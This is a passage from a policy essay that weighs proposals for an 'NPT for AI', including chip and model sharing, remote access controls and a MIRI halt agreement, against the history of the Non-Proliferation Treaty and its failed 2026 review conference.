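| Chips in its own data centers | A research reactor | The chips, until they wear out or become outdated |
| A copy of a frontier model | None | Everything except later versions |

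O'Keefe worries that a state could take its share of the benefits, especially chips or models, and then leave the agreement. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a state, and that by leaving it would keep a fraction *s* of that value and gain *G* from doing what the agreement forbids. It has a reason to stay only if

10 > 10*s* + *G*.

If the state only uses models on foreign computers, *s* is close to zero and *G* would have to exceed 10 for leaving to benefit it. If it has a copy of a model and keeps 80% of the value, any *G* above 2 is enough. AI has one advantage over plutonium here, because a copied model soon falls behind the latest version. If the copy's value to the state halves in a year, the state keeps only 40% and *G* would have to exceed 6. Regular updates therefore give members a reason to stay, but they don't make the old copy less dangerous.

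By this reasoning, suppliers should offer remote use and keep the models in their own countries. They could then watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and cut off a country that broke the rules. The recipient would see this control as a drawback. A health ministry may not want to send patients' records through foreign servers, and an army certainly won't send its plans. If Washington offered remote access to a country in exchange for giving up its own AI program, any country that had relied on Anthropic's best models would remember June's export order.

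A supplier could make the offer more reliable without giving away a model. It could put the computers in a neutral country, promise a long notice period before cutting anyone off, or let a group of members decide on suspensions together. O'Keefe wants shared procedures of this kind to restrain the most powerful members. These measures would reassure recipients but slow the supplier's response to misuse, and an attacker who needs only an afternoon with the model could finish during a delay of a few weeks.

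Washington has considered using chips as a bargaining tool, though not under the name Chips for Peace. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". It also recommended better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. That may be sensible trade policy, but India and Israel never joined the NPT, and both have nuclear weapons. A diplomat from a country that gave up the nuclear option decades ago could reasonably ask what it got in return.

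### Why the NPT succeeded where Baruch failed

The NPT offered a narrower exchange than the Baruch Plan. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members promised never to acquire any. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament but sets no date for it.

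In a 2025 RAND paper that Hatz summarizes, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the balance of power. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither would lose its position by agreeing to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which both wanted to do. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad AI agreement until they share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in restraining themselves together.

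This explanation fits the superpowers well, but it fits the states that gave something up less well. Many of them were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons or wanted assurance that their neighbors would also hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress such guarantees, along with the threats that great powers made against states that did not comply. Subsidized access to a chatbot would do little for a government that feared a neighbor's AI-equipped army. An AI agreement might also need military guarantees, which O'Keefe's package does not include.

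The treaty also took a long time to succeed. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the early NPT lacked effective verification and many of the countries that mattered most. India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil declined to join, as did France and China, which waited until 1992. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but that result also depended on decades of pressure, alliances and luck, not on the treaty's text alone.

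The treaty was also easier to sustain because, once a country has second-strike capability, more warheads add little to its security. This made Washington and Moscow more willing to accept limits on their arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not know whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If developers learn to build systems that are safe and good enough, the leading powers may stop taking risks for small improvements, and limiting AI to a few countries could be enough. If a more powerful system is always worth the risk, those few countries will keep racing one another. NPT+ would then reduce the number of developers who could lose control of an AI system, but it would not stop the most capable ones from taking that risk.

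The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a different exchange for people who consider that risk unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Everyone, including the leaders, would stop, so the proposal avoids the NPT's division between members with the weapon and those without it. Such an agreement would also be much harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

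### An unpopular success

The NPT review conference that broke up over Iran in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a consensus document. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three consecutive failures had never happened before, although this time the members came remarkably close to agreement. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called the failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

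The disarmament promise was also in trouble. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened between the first and fourth drafts, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, and a successor to New START. They also cut a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024. In *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Chatham House blames those five powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously, along with the Iran war. Inter Press Service (2026) notes that the members failed to agree even after softening the nuclear powers' obligations.

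One deleted passage, especially relevant to AI, said that extending the NPT indefinitely did not mean that the nuclear powers could keep their weapons indefinitely. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could have demanded disarmament as a condition of renewing it. They won some commitments but gave up the threat to let the treaty lapse. An AI agreement that expired after ten years unless the leading countries had kept their promises would leave the other countries with more influence, but it would also give every member a date on which to leave.

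Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the conference that nuclear powers were wrong to assume they could neglect their side of the bargain and others would still keep theirs. Many governments had already acted on this complaint in 2017, when 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. To a diplomat who worked on that treaty, "an NPT for AI" may sound like a proposal to let a few rich countries keep the best AI and promise to treat other countries fairly later.

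Despite this resentment, only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving the treaty. Delegates at the conference repeatedly voiced general support for it, and China's representative still called it a cornerstone. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds strong rhetorical support but weak follow-through. States that dislike the terms evidently still prefer the treaty to a world without it, and some may see an imperfect AI agreement the same way.

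Praise for the NPT is probably safest with allies of the nuclear powers, who got both protection and reactors from the arrangement. Even in Washington, it may be less persuasive than a speaker hopes. The American representative told the conference that the review process might have lost its relevance, and blamed Iran for holding the other members hostage. An official who shares that view could hear "an NPT for AI" as a promise of month-long meetings in which any member can block the result.

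With states that resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an advocate would do better to acknowledge the grievance and say what the leading AI countries would give up, by what date, and what other states could do if those countries failed to deliver. The Finnish institute FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* recommends starting with reciprocal steps to reduce risk. If the advocate can offer only remote access and a pledge of future fairness, diplomats will probably recognize the offer, because their predecessors accepted a similar one in 1968.
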